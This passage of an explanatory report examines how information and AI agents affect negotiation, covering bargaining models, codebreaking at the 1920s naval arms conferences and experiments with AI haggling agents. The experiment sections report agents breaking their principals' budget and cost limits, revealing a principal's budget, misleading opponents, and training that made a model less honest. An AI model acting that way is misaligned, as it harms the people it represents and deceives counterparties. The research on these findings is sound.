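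For an offer *x* between 30 and 50, the follower's figure turns out to be higher than the offer with probability (50 − *x*)/40. In those cases, refusing gains it (50 − *x*)/2 on average. So learning is worth

(50 − *x*)²/80,

which is 5 units if the leader offers 30 and about 2.8 if it offers 35.

A leader that expects an informed follower will offer 35, because the extra 5 units make acceptance more likely. If learning costs less than 2.8 units, the follower learns even when it expects an offer of 35. It then refuses whenever the figure it learns is above 35, which happens 37.5% of the time. If learning costs more than 5 units, the follower never learns, and the two always agree.

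When the cost is between 2.8 and 5, the follower learns some of the time in equilibrium, and the leader offers between 30 and 35. If the leader were sure that the follower would stay ignorant, it would offer 30, and the follower would then want to learn. If the leader were sure that the follower would learn, it would offer 35, and the follower would no longer want to.

| Cost of learning | Chance the follower learns | Leader's offer | Chance of no deal |
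|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 35 | 38% |
| 4 | 87% | 32 | 39% |
| Just under 5 | 80% | 30 | 40% |
| 6 | 0% | 30 | 0% |

Negotiations are most likely to fail when learning is moderately expensive. As the cost rises, the follower is willing to learn only if it expects a tougher offer. Fewer followers learn, but a larger share of those who do walk away, so the risk of failure rises until the cost reaches that moderate level.

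The difference between 38% and 40% is small, though, compared with the jump from zero. If AI forecasting cut the cost from 6 to 4, talks that had always succeeded would fail 39% of the time, and making the forecasts free would barely help. Free learning does benefit the follower, whose average rises from 30 to about 38, while the leader's falls from 70 to about 56.

The results differ when uncertainty about the follower's strength is large relative to what a war would cost the two sides. The leader then makes a lower offer to a follower it thinks is informed, much like the leader that gambled on 20. A follower that has discovered it is weak accepts this offer, but one that has learned nothing refuses it, so learning prevents some wars. The risk of war is still highest at moderate costs, because the leader sometimes makes the low offer to a follower that never learned.

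Gibilisco and colleagues leave out some ways of avoiding the problem, because the leader in their model cannot study the follower's strength and the follower cannot show what it has found. They suggest that a state might publicise a military exercise while keeping the results secret. In the example, that would raise the leader's offer from 30 to 35. Where uncertainty is high, the follower would rather prove that it had learned nothing, which is much harder.

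### Private and shared forecasts

A negotiator can know the facts and still not know what the other side will do. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) describes two players who decide separately whether to invest in a project. If both invest, each gets the project's value, which is equally likely to be 2, 0.75 or −1. A player who invests alone gets 1 less, and a player who stays out gets nothing. Player 1 knows the project's value. Player 2 sees only a rough signal, which is good when the value is 2, bad when it is −1 and random when it is 0.75.

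Player 2 invests when the signal is good, and player 1 invests unless the value is −1. They do equally well when the value is 2 or −1. When it is 0.75, player 1 always invests, but player 2 invests only half the time. Player 1 therefore sometimes invests alone and averages 0.25, while player 2 never invests alone and averages 0.375. Player 1 knows everything about the project but does worse, because player 2's rough information makes player 2 hard to predict.

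Awaya and Krishna compare two players, not one player before and after learning the project's value, and player 1 would not gain by forgetting that value. The ranking of the two players reverses if the middle value is below one half. Player 1 could gain by sharing the true value, because if player 2 believed it, both could invest when the value is 0.75, and each would get the full 0.75.

Sharing a forecast can also make a deal possible between rivals who are both too confident. Suppose two states can divide 100 units peacefully or fight for all of them, and each would lose 10 units in a war. Each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, so each expects 65 from a war, and no division can give both that much. If the leader privately learns that its true chance is 50%, it will settle for 40, but the follower still wants 65, and together they need 105. If the leader shares the forecast and both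 sides believe it, each will accept 40, which leaves 20 units to divide between them.

The leader can't just announce its forecast, because the follower would expect a lying leader to announce the same thing. The follower has to trust the forecaster, perhaps because of its public record or because both sides chose it. Evidence that both sides can see for themselves may also convince the follower. Gibilisco and colleagues cite Tchaouchev's research on fifteenth-century artillery, in which uncertainty about cannons fuelled conflict until battlefield demonstrations brought states' beliefs closer together.

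Scholars disagree about whether mutual over-optimism can cause wars between rational states. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) argues that it can't when war requires both sides to prefer fighting. A confident state that sees an equally confident opponent should suspect that the opponent has information it lacks, and lower its estimate of its own chances of winning. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) replies that standard bargaining models connect optimism to war. An optimistic state may risk a tough offer, as the leader did when it offered 20, or take costly steps to prove its strength. This reply seems stronger for the bargains considered here, where one party can bring about a war by refusing an offer. If Fey and Ramsay are right, shared forecasts would prevent fewer wars, because rational opponents would already have learned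 much of the same information from each other's behaviour.

The value of a forecast also depends on what it predicts. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) ask whether any bargaining procedure could guarantee peace when either side is free to attack. If the two sides agree on who would probably win and are unsure only about each other's costs of fighting, some procedure can guarantee peace. If they are unsure about the payoffs of war in general, no procedure can, which is related to the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem about buyers and sellers with private valuations. If they are unsure only about who would win, peace may depend on how costly the war would be or on a third party's subsidy. A trusted forecast of the winner would be especially valuable because it would leave only the uncertainty about costs.

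Sharing information also hurts some negotiators. In the earlier example, the leader with a no-deal outcome of 30 offered 40 because it didn't know the follower's minimum. Suppose a confidential auditor can now certify minimums, and the leader promises 41 to any follower that proves its minimum is 40. Followers with a minimum of 40 will accept, so the leader can assume that any follower without a certificate has a minimum of 20 and offer it 20 instead of 40. These weaker followers are worse off even though nobody has to use the auditor.

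Public forecasts can also prevent agreements to share risk. Awaya and Krishna credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with pointing out in 1971 that public information can do harm. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of ending up with 80 units while the other gets 20. If both dislike risk, they would agree in advance to take 50 each. But if a reliable forecast first shows which country will get 80, that country has no reason to agree.

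### Who gains from information

Information is sure to help a negotiator when the other side cannot react to it, such as when the negotiator has kept it secret or the other side has already made its move. If the two sides would have reached a deal anyway, the negotiator's gain comes out of the other side's share.

The other side gains instead if it knows about the holder's foresight and the holder's best response to pressure is to give way. A leader with much to lose from a crash should therefore worry about being known to foresee everything.

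Both sides can gain when ignorance would have made them miss a deal or fail to coordinate, but only if the better-informed side shares the benefit. When the leader's no-deal outcome was 50, knowing the follower's minimum was worth 5 units to the leader. The leader could offer the follower 2.5 more than its minimum in return for proof of that minimum, and both would come out 2.5 ahead on average. When the leader's no-deal outcome was 30, no such bargain was possible, because the follower would have lost 10 units on average by disclosing its minimum and the leader would have gained the same 10. The leader could then get the information only by taking it or by pressuring the follower to reveal it.

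## What happened at naval arms talks when one side could read the others' messages?

The United States, Britain and Japan met three times between 1921 and 1930 to negotiate limits on their navies, and each time at least one government was secretly reading another's telegrams. The historian John Ferris compares the three conferences in *Gentlemen's Agreements and Gentlemen's Mail*, a study for the US National Security Agency. He warns that it is hard to judge how secret information affects diplomacy, because leaders seldom write down what they thought of it. So for each conference we have to ask what the side with the information would have done without it.

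### Washington, 1921–22

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 with a plan he had kept secret. The United States, Britain and Japan would stop building battleships and scrap many they already had, leaving their tonnage in the ratio 10 to 10 to 6. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, asked for 7. American and Japanese naval officers thought the difference might decide whether Japan could hold off the American fleet in a war.

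The State and War Departments funded a small codebreaking bureau in New York, later known as the American Black Chamber, run by Herbert Yardley, a former State Department code clerk. Yardley could read Japan's diplomatic code but had little success against Britain's secret codes. On 2 December his staff decoded a telegram that Tokyo had sent its delegates on 28 November. *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985) lists the four positions it contained, from best to worst for Japan. The tonnages below assume the 525,000 tons the final treaty allowed the United States.

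| Ratio | Japan's battleship tonnage | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 7 | 367,500 | None |
| 10 to 6.5 | 341,250 | None |
| 10 to 6 | 315,000 | Japan keeps the new battleship *Mutsu*, and the powers freeze or reduce their Pacific fortifications |
| 10 to 6 | 315,000 | None (Hughes's original plan, which the delegates were to avoid if possible) |

*The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a National Security Agency biographical article, takes the view that this telegram decided the matter. On this account, Hughes could see that Japan would accept 6 if he waited, so he waited, and Tokyo gave way about a week later. The article quotes Yardley, a keen poker player, as saying that stud poker isn't very difficult once you have seen your opponent's hidden card. Other decrypts showed that the Japanese government was steering newspapers to support the demand for 7, so Hughes could discount Kato's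 talk of public pressure.

Without the telegram, Hughes might have settled on 6.5, which Kato had permission to accept. Japan would then have had 26,250 more tons, equal to three-quarters of a battleship of the largest size the treaty allowed. If Hughes had conceded the full 7, Japan would have gained one and a half such ships.

But Hughes showed little sign of being about to concede anything. In a November cable, which the State Department published as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he already called the 10 to 6 ratio essential and quoted a public statement in which Kato asked for only "slightly greater than 60 percent". Ambassador Warren reported from Tokyo on 23 November that the Japanese government badly wanted an agreement and would probably not support Kato in an extreme position. Ferris adds that the *New York Times* guessed Japan's limit. NSA's *The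 Black Chamber* (2021) describes the decrypts as varying in importance, since some arrived late and repeated what the press had already printed, though even these helped show which reports were true.

Japan also had a strong reason to settle. When Kato asked naval leaders in Tokyo for their opinion, they replied that they still considered a 10:7 ratio essential, but thought a failed conference would start a building race that Japan could not win (quoted in Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons*).

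Markle concludes that the decrypts confirmed Hughes's position but did not change it, because his aims stayed the same throughout. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the telegram mainly showed Hughes that he need not concede, and a negotiator who stands firm because of a decrypt looks the same as one who would have stood firm anyway. Warren's reports support Markle's conclusion better, since they gave Hughes much the same advice without any codebreaking. The decrypts probably made Hughes more comfortable waiting, and they may have saved him from conceding three-quarters of a battleship.

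Hughes also did not take everything he could. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), let Japan keep the *Mutsu* and froze fortifications in Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and several Japanese islands. Japan therefore got the third position on its list rather than the fourth. The freeze mattered a great deal to Japan, and Hughes gave up little by agreeing to it, because two senators in his delegation had already warned that Congress would not pay for the navy's plans in the Pacific. He did not need codebreakers to find this trade, because Kato had discussed it with the chief British delegate, Arthur Balfour, on 1 December, the day before Yardley's staff decoded the telegram, and had agreed that Balfour could tell Hughes.

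On the same day, Kato warned Tokyo that if the talks failed, a naval race would leave Japan with less than 60% of American strength. The Americans read that cable too. Japan would thus have done worse without a deal than with the one on offer, and Ferris thinks the intelligence would have supported a much tougher American demand. But Hughes had publicly presented 10 to 6 as a fair reflection of existing strength, so asking for more would have been awkward.

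This was a cooperative outcome by the definitions used here, because Japan kept a real share of the surplus and the United States had not first worsened Japan's alternatives. Ferris argues that Japan did best of the three in naval terms. It scrapped far fewer ships than the others, while the United States gave up the most. Kato told colleagues that the ratio would constrain two powers much stronger than Japan.

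Yardley's bureau also helped Hughes in a smaller dispute with Japan in those months, over telegraph cables on the Pacific island of Yap. According to NSA's *Yardley and Yap*, the decrypts showed that Japan was eager to settle as long as the United States recognised its League of Nations mandate over the island. They also showed that Britain and France, which had backed Japan, were moving towards the American position. Hughes recognised the mandate and got what he wanted on the cable to Guam. News that a rival is losing its backers is especially useful to a negotiator, because it means the longer the rival holds out, the worse off it will be without a deal.

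### Geneva, 1927

The Washington treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, and the navies began competing to build those instead. The three powers met at Geneva in 1927 to stop this new race. This time the British had the advantage. Their Government Code and Cypher School, which Ferris considers the best codebreaking agency of the period, read all the main American and Japanese systems and could intercept the traffic to and from Europe. Yardley's bureau, which had lost more than half its staff to budget cuts in 1924, gave the American negotiators nothing.

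The conference collapsed anyway. Britain was willing to extend the 5 to 5 to 3 ratio to cruisers, but only at a total tonnage that no American government would pay to match. The Americans wanted a lower total that Congress would fund. The two countries also disagreed about how many heavy cruisers (those with 8-inch guns) each should have, and Japan wanted its share of the ratio raised from 3 to 3.5.

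Britain preferred no treaty to one that limited it to a small cruiser fleet, while the United States preferred no treaty to paying for a large one. Reading American telegrams could reveal this disagreement to the British but not resolve it. The two countries reached an agreement three years later, after a new British prime minister had accepted the American figure, so a change in what Britain wanted seems to have mattered more than anything its codebreakers learned.

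### London, 1930

That prime minister was Ramsay MacDonald, who took office in 1929. He cared less about the size of the British fleet than about winning American support for disarmament in Europe. Before the London conference opened in January 1930, he had agreed to scrap more ships than any other country, cut Britain's cruiser tonnage to the American level, and let the United States build more new cruisers than Britain. Ferris thinks these concessions crippled British sea power in the long run. Codebreaking could not prevent them because MacDonald made them deliberately.

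Britain had an enormous information advantage once the talks began. The delegations had to cable home from London, where the British could easily intercept their messages. The file from the conference holds 397 decrypts. Ferris believes the codebreakers mastered every delegation's traffic, but Webster finds in *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930* that they read American ciphers only in part, and that the French and Italians sent many of their most important papers by courier. Both agree that Britain read the Japanese messages extremely well. The United States had closed Yardley's bureau a few months earlier. The US Navy's codebreakers warned that the American delegation's codes would be "hopelessly compromised" and offered a safer system, but the government did not accept it.

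The hardest problem was heavy cruisers. The Americans wanted 21 and the British hoped to hold them to 18. If the United States took more than 18, Japan would ask for more than 12, and Britain would then need more than 15. Japan also wanted 70% of American strength in these ships, while the Americans insisted on 60%.

Robert Craigie, Britain's chief negotiator, devised a compromise. The United States would have the right to 18 heavy cruisers but would not start building the last three until the end of the treaty period. Japan would formally accept the lower ratio, but in practice it would have nearly 70% while the treaty lasted. Craigie secretly suggested that the Japanese fall back on this idea if they reached deadlock with the Americans. He could then follow the talks and the effect of his own pressure by reading both delegations' reports. Decrypts had also shown that politicians in Tokyo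 were promising to make the admirals accept the best deal the delegates could get. On 13 March the delegations reached a provisional agreement that included his formula.

Ferris calls this a triumph, and it is the clearest case in the three conferences of secret information helping to produce a deal. He concedes that the formula was fairly obvious and that Craigie might have succeeded without the decrypts, though with much more difficulty. Craigie did roughly what a neutral AI mediator would do, except that neither side had agreed to show him its position and he steered both towards smaller building programmes because Britain wanted them. He also hid his part from the Americans, with whom Britain had an understanding that it would not use Japan against them.

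The next decrypts did more harm than good. On 14 March the codebreakers read a message of 8 February in which the Japanese Admiralty suggested that the delegates steer the talks towards failure if Britain and the United States kept ignoring Japan's demands. But they took only five days to read a telegram of 14 March in which Japan's delegates recommended the compromise. The historian Peter Mauch, in a commentary published with Webster's, points out that Rear Admiral Hori, who wrote the February message, was a known supporter of naval limits. Mauch suggests that officers like Hori needed Western concessions to overcome the hardliners at home.

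The British believed the threat. They alerted the Americans without revealing how they knew, and both governments told their ambassadors to press Tokyo. But Japan's foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro, already favoured the deal and was quietly gathering support for it. The head of the Japanese delegation complained in a telegram that the pressure felt like coercion and had hardened his naval colleagues' position. MacDonald apologised to him, perhaps because he had read the telegram. Tokyo accepted the compromise on 1 April, and Ferris thinks it would have done so without the pressure.

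The decrypts also missed one of the most important facts, which was that Japan's modern heavy cruisers weighed about a third more than its navy admitted. The excess came from either cheating or inexperience in design. By weight, Japan had a ratio of 5 to 3.8 in cruisers and other lighter warships, better than the 5 to 3.5 it had demanded. Japan's civilian negotiators did not know this either, so Britain could not have learned it from their telegrams. Intercepted messages reveal what negotiators believe and intend, but checking what a country has built requires measuring the ships.

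### Why the advantage stayed small

Britain was the best at codebreaking in 1921 but learned little of use at the Washington talks, because it could not tap the cables that carried the key telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. Ferris sees this as a strong argument for hosting conferences in one's own capital. A government with the best AI forecaster could face a similar problem if it lacked the private information the forecaster needed.

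Even good information was often hard to use. In 1930 the decrypts showed that the Japanese government was very worried about money and was renegotiating large loans in London. An open threat would have angered Tokyo and upset the British and American central banks, which wanted Japan to join the gold standard, so Craigie and his colleagues only hinted at what a new naval race would cost.

The negotiating governments also wanted similar things. Ferris describes them as liberal governments that had few real secrets from each other. British leaders in 1930 accepted the 5 to 5 to 3 ratio as legitimate, so they did not use their knowledge of Japan's fears to push Japan below it. Ferris suspects that an American negotiator might have suffered badly against a hostile power with the advantage Britain had in 1930. The three conferences are therefore weak evidence of how a leader would treat a rival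 it wanted to weaken.

Historians can rarely prove from the surviving records that a decrypt caused a minister's action. According to Webster, British officials burned the comments they had written on the decrypts, and it is often unclear who read them. Historians can still compare the date of a decrypt with what a minister did next, as in the case of MacDonald's apology.

### After the secret came out

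Yardley, out of work in the Depression, published *The American Black Chamber* in June 1931. It sold thousands of copies in Japan, where newspapers ran headlines such as "Treachery at the Washington Conference". Critics blamed Foreign Minister Shidehara, who had been ambassador in Washington during the talks, for failing to change the codes, and used the charge to attack the whole cabinet.

Ferris argues that the revelations, together with news of the pressure on Tokyo in 1930, discredited both treaties and the Japanese liberals who had made them, and that this helped lead Japan toward the Pacific War. The broad claim is hard to test, because many naval officers had hated the ratio from the start. Costlow cites an account that Kato Kanji, a leading hardliner, was seen in tears on the day Japan accepted it, shouting that war with America had begun. Yardley's book gave such men evidence that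 the Americans had cheated, and it did the most damage to the politicians most willing to compromise.

The United States also lost much of its ability to read Japanese communications. Japan's foreign ministry sought permission to buy 138 copies of the book to warn its embassies, and soon began replacing its hand-operated codes with cipher machines. In October 1931 the US Navy reported that a foreign power, almost certainly Japan, had completely changed the code systems the Navy had used to track that country's naval activity. The Navy expected breaking the new ones to occupy its entire codebreaking staff for at least two years.

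## Does the side with the stronger AI negotiator get the better deal?

The side with the stronger AI negotiator usually gets the better deal. In experiments with ordinary goods, users with the weaker model lost between about 1% and 14% of the price. But the models of 2025 and early 2026 were surprisingly bad at using advantages such as knowing what the other side wanted or being in less of a hurry. Later results suggest that AI agents can exploit such knowledge in simple bargains, but less reliably in long ones.

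### A market with two grades of agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a second-hand market that AI agents ran for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. An agent then haggled for them on the company's Slack, and nobody could step in. Each person had $100 to spend, and afterwards they exchanged the actual goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

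Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus made about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Items sold through Opus were also seven percentage points more likely to sell, though chance could explain that difference. When Anthropic compared prices for the same item across the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, above its $60 asking price, after several buyers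 competed for it. Haiku sold the same ruby for $35, after starting with an asking price of $40.

Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap probably overstates how much buyers lost by having the weaker agent, because the two groups of deals didn't cover the same items. The same-item estimate of $2.45 is a better guide. Even that may overstate the effect of haggling skill, since Opus agents might have been better at finding good opportunities, though their users benefited either way.

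Telling an agent to be tough made little difference. Sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1, too little to distinguish from chance. Buyers who wanted aggressive bargaining didn't pay less either. People chose their own instructions, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of models, which Anthropic assigned at random.

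### The losers did not notice

After the markets closed, participants looked at their results from all four markets without knowing which model had represented them in each. Twenty-eight people had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. On a seven-point fairness scale where 4 means fair to both parties, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06.

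With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a mild preference. But these people saw both sets of results. People normally see only one outcome, so they have even less chance of noticing that a better agent would have got more.

### Wider gaps and broken limits

Haiku 4.5 was fairly capable, but *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested wider capability gaps by having nine models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents were told the retail price, but only the seller was told the wholesale cost and only the buyer was told its budget.

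When two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, bargained with each other, they settled about 6% below the retail price. Weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid 1% to 2% more than that price, and weaker models selling to it got 7% to 14% less. The worst seller was GPT-3.5, the oldest OpenAI model in the test.

The 14% is the fall in the price, although Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), describes it as lost profit. The percentage loss of profit would be larger. A dealer who buys something for $75 and sells it for $100 makes $25, but only $11 if the price drops by 14%.

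Weak agents also broke explicit limits. Some budgets were below the seller's cost, so the right decision was to walk away. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, went over its budget in about 12% of cases and sold below cost in about 8%, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, and the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price.

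Models still differ in newer tests. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models haggled with simulated suppliers, and scores varied about four times as much between models as between types of supplier. None of the models got suppliers' prices all the way down to cost.

However, a model's general ability doesn't determine how well it bargains against models from other companies. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini bargained, the buyer got 42% of the surplus and the seller 58%. Giving the buyer the stronger GPT-5.2 raised its share to 52%, while giving it to the seller raised the seller's share to 65%. But when the top models from three companies sold to one another, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the surplus, compared with 43% for GPT-5.2 and 48% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3-Max was about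 as good as GPT-5.2 at finding contracts that created value when each bargained with a copy of itself, but it was worse at securing a share of the surplus as a seller. A country that leads in AI generally might therefore not have the best negotiator, and it should test its models at bargaining before it relies on them.

### Agents that know more and gain nothing

A leader might also have better information about the follower, as the codebreakers did at the naval talks. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can benefit from such information. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car, with ten terms to settle, including the price, the delivery date and the warranty. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 trials. A score of 0 means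 a deal is no better for that side than walking away, and 1 means it is ideal. The scores are averages over the talks that ended in a deal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

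Informing the buyer changed almost nothing. Informing the seller helped the buyer and left the seller slightly worse off. Informing both agents raised their combined score from 1.10 to 1.15, but the buyer got all of the gain.

The buyer's gain is too large for chance to explain, but the seller's loss is small enough that chance might explain it. Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 and found almost the same gain for the buyer, a smaller loss for the seller, and no rise in failed talks. So the information fairly clearly didn't help sellers, though whether it hurt them is less clear.

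The agents did understand what they had been told. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers' written reasoning identified the seller's main priorities with over 70% accuracy. Their instructions were to leave the other side with just enough to accept. But informed sellers tended to treat the list as a guide to what to give away. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost no increase in price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much each side cared about price.

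The seller used the list badly. The buyer didn't know the seller had it, so couldn't have reacted to it. In the earlier game of Chicken, foresight hurt a driver because the other driver knew about it and reacted. Cosentino and colleagues had agents write down a trade before each offer, saying what they would give and what they wanted for it. The individual offers looked more sensible, but the final deals were no more efficient.

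Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, when only one side knew the other's limit, that side got the smaller share of the surplus. Standard theory predicts the opposite. Two copies of the same model bargained over cheap groceries for up to six rounds, with both naming a price at the same time in each round. Claude Opus 4.7 sellers got 28% of the surplus when only they knew the other side's limit and 64% when only the buyer did. GPT-5.5 sellers got 41% and 67%.

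Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed agents made concessions towards ambitious prices proposed by the uninformed ones. An agent that doesn't know a buyer will pay at most $2.50 might well ask for $3, which an agent that knows the limit may not try. The informed agents also misled their opponents about their own limits, but this did not get them better prices.

Training can remove this weakness. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make as much money as possible when buying from an untrained copy of itself. When the buyer knew the seller's limit, training raised its share by more than a third of the surplus. Training also made the model less honest. Each training run used eight chips for at most a day, which any government could afford. A negotiator that wastes information could therefore learn to exploit it quite quickly, and the other side might not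 know it had changed.

### Agents that ignore their own strength

A negotiator who has other offers and plenty of time should be able to hold out for more. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house, with each model playing both sides. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People who had done the same exercise typically settled at $230,000.

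The instructions then gave one side a stronger or weaker bargaining position. A strong seller had plenty of interested buyers and no need to hurry, while a weak seller needed to sell the house in a recession. The median sale price was $232,500 in both cases with GPT-4.1-mini, and $235,000 in both with GPT-4.1-nano. With o4-mini, the strong seller got less than the weak one, about $226,000 compared with $235,000.

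The experiment was flawed, though, because it kept the limits at $225,000 and $235,000. An agent that looked only at those figures would have seen no change in its position. A seller in a hurry should still have accepted less, because impatience weakens a bargainer even when its limit is fixed.

The models in Liang and Xu's experiment did respond to impatience. Their instructions specified how much of the deal's value each side would lose per round of delay, such as 10% for one and 60% for the other. In talks between the three companies' top models, buyers got 81% of the surplus when they were the patient side and 46% when they were the impatient side. Standard theory predicts 91% and 13%. Patience increased the buyers' share, as expected, but the splits were closer to equal than the theory predicts, much as they are when people bargain.

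AI agents may use leverage when it is stated as a number but overlook it when it is part of a story. The two experiments also used different models, and the top models may just be better at using leverage. In either case, a government would be wise to tell its delegate exactly how much each month of delay would cost, rather than leave it to work out the figure from a briefing on the economy.

### How both findings can be true

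In Project Deal and in Zhu and colleagues' study, the two sides had different models. In the experiments on information and leverage, both sides usually had copies of the same model, but one side had extra knowledge or a stronger position. A model can easily be better than its rival at haggling even if neither is good at using a list of the other's priorities.

An agent can haggle well without knowing much about its opponent. A good one opens with an ambitious price, concedes slowly and remembers its limit. In the sale of the ruby, Opus started $20 higher than Haiku. In Liang and Xu's experiment, GPT-5.2 earned more than GPT-5-mini as a seller partly by holding out longer. If the first price offered has as much influence as Cosentino and colleagues found, opening well could account for much of a strong model's advantage.

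An agent has to plan over several rounds to use a list of the other side's priorities. A seller who learns that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior has to hold it back, wait for the buyer to ask, and then charge for it. The agents could describe such a plan but rarely carried it out.

So a leader with the better model could expect some gain from it, but giving that model the follower's secrets might have added nothing in early 2026. In a simple deal, the leader's officials could use the secrets themselves. If they knew that the follower would accept 30 units, they could order the delegate to offer 30 and refuse to change the offer, though this is harder when a deal has ten terms.

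### What newer models can do

By late 2026 most of the models in these experiments were several generations old. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In the simplest bargain, one side named a price and the other could only accept or refuse. For all ten models, sellers who named the price and alone knew the buyer's limit earned more than sellers in talks where both sides knew only that a deal was possible. When the buyer named the price, the same knowledge did not help the seller for nine of the ten models.

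This fits the earlier examples, in which knowing the other side's minimum helped a party that could make a final offer. It also helps explain the odd result with the groceries, where neither side could make a final offer until the last round. But some of the ten models dated from 2025, so the simplicity of the bargain may matter more here than progress in AI. In longer talks, the value of private knowledge varied by model.

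A second game, in which two agents swapped goods, shows clearer signs of progress. Erdogan and colleagues compared talks in which each agent knew only the order of the other's preferences with talks in which both knew the exact values. Some swaps gave one agent a chance to gain at the other's expense. The GPT-6 Sol agent with the better chance used the exact values to gain 11 percentage points of the maximum total, but its partner lost 22.5, so their combined total fell by about as much as the first agent gained. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 did something similar, but Claude Sonnet 5 used the exact values to find swaps that were better for both sides.

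Newer models are also less likely to accept a deal that loses money. In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest group of models did so in 19% of negotiations and the top group never did. But Claude Sonnet 5 still tried to accept a losing offer in 13 of Erdogan and colleagues' 270 negotiations. In 11 of those cases, it had written in its reasoning that it should refuse.

All of these models had little time to reason, so they may do better with more. Erdogan and colleagues also didn't pit their newest models against much weaker ones, so it is hard to know whether a gap like the one in Project Deal has grown or shrunk.

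### From ping-pong balls to treaties

Suppose two states both negotiate with GPT-5-mini, and the leader then upgrades to GPT-5.2. If Liang and Xu's results carried over to states, the leader's share of the surplus would rise by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the 100-unit example, where the surplus was 30, that is 2 or 3 units. Cutting the follower's no-deal outcome from 30 to 10 gained the leader 10 units. By this rough estimate, a lead of one grade of model would be worth far less than the ability to impose a damaging blockade, though a wider gap in skill could be worth more.

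However, there are good reasons to doubt that these results would carry over to treaty negotiations. The agents in Project Deal couldn't consult anyone, while ministers would read a treaty before signing it. They would probably notice if an AI delegate had broken a clear limit, as Qwen2.5-7B often did, but would find it much harder to tell when a delegate had stayed within its limits and could have got a better deal.

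Treaties also cover many issues at once, so they are more like the car with ten terms than a second-hand bicycle. A trade across several issues settled the battleship ratio at Washington, and Cosentino and colleagues' agents were bad at such trades. But states also make thousands of smaller bargains over purchases, loans and tariffs. An advantage of a few per cent on each would add up, and the consumer experiments are a better guide to these bargains than to a single arms treaty.

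The finding that people didn't notice their losses may apply to governments better than the price findings do. A follower that thinks it has been treated fairly has no reason to buy better tools or look for allies. The Japanese public learned of the American codebreaking only from Yardley's book, nearly ten years after the terms were settled. A suspicious government could rerun the negotiation with different models, as Anthropic did, to see what a stronger one would have achieved. But it would need access to the stronger model, which a follower may not have.

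## If both sides have AI help, do they agree on more or cancel each other out?

If both sides have equally good AI help, they will probably agree on more, but any help that only wins one side a bigger share will cancel out. AI can help when talks fail because people overlook a trade or bargain clumsily, but it can do much less when each side has a reason to hide what it would accept.

### Creating value and claiming it

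Negotiation researchers distinguish between creating value, which increases the surplus, and claiming value, which takes a larger share of it. An AI delegate creates value when it finds that one country cares more about fishing rights and the other more about tariffs, and claims value when it opens with an extreme demand and waits.

Suppose A and B have a surplus of 30 to divide, and each can pay 3 units for a tool that only helps its user claim a larger share. If only one side has the tool, it gets 21 and the other gets 9. If both or neither have it, each gets 15. The table shows what A and B get after paying for their tools.

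| Claiming tool | B doesn't buy | B buys |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't buy | 15, 15 | 9, 18 |
| A buys | 18, 9 | 12, 12 |

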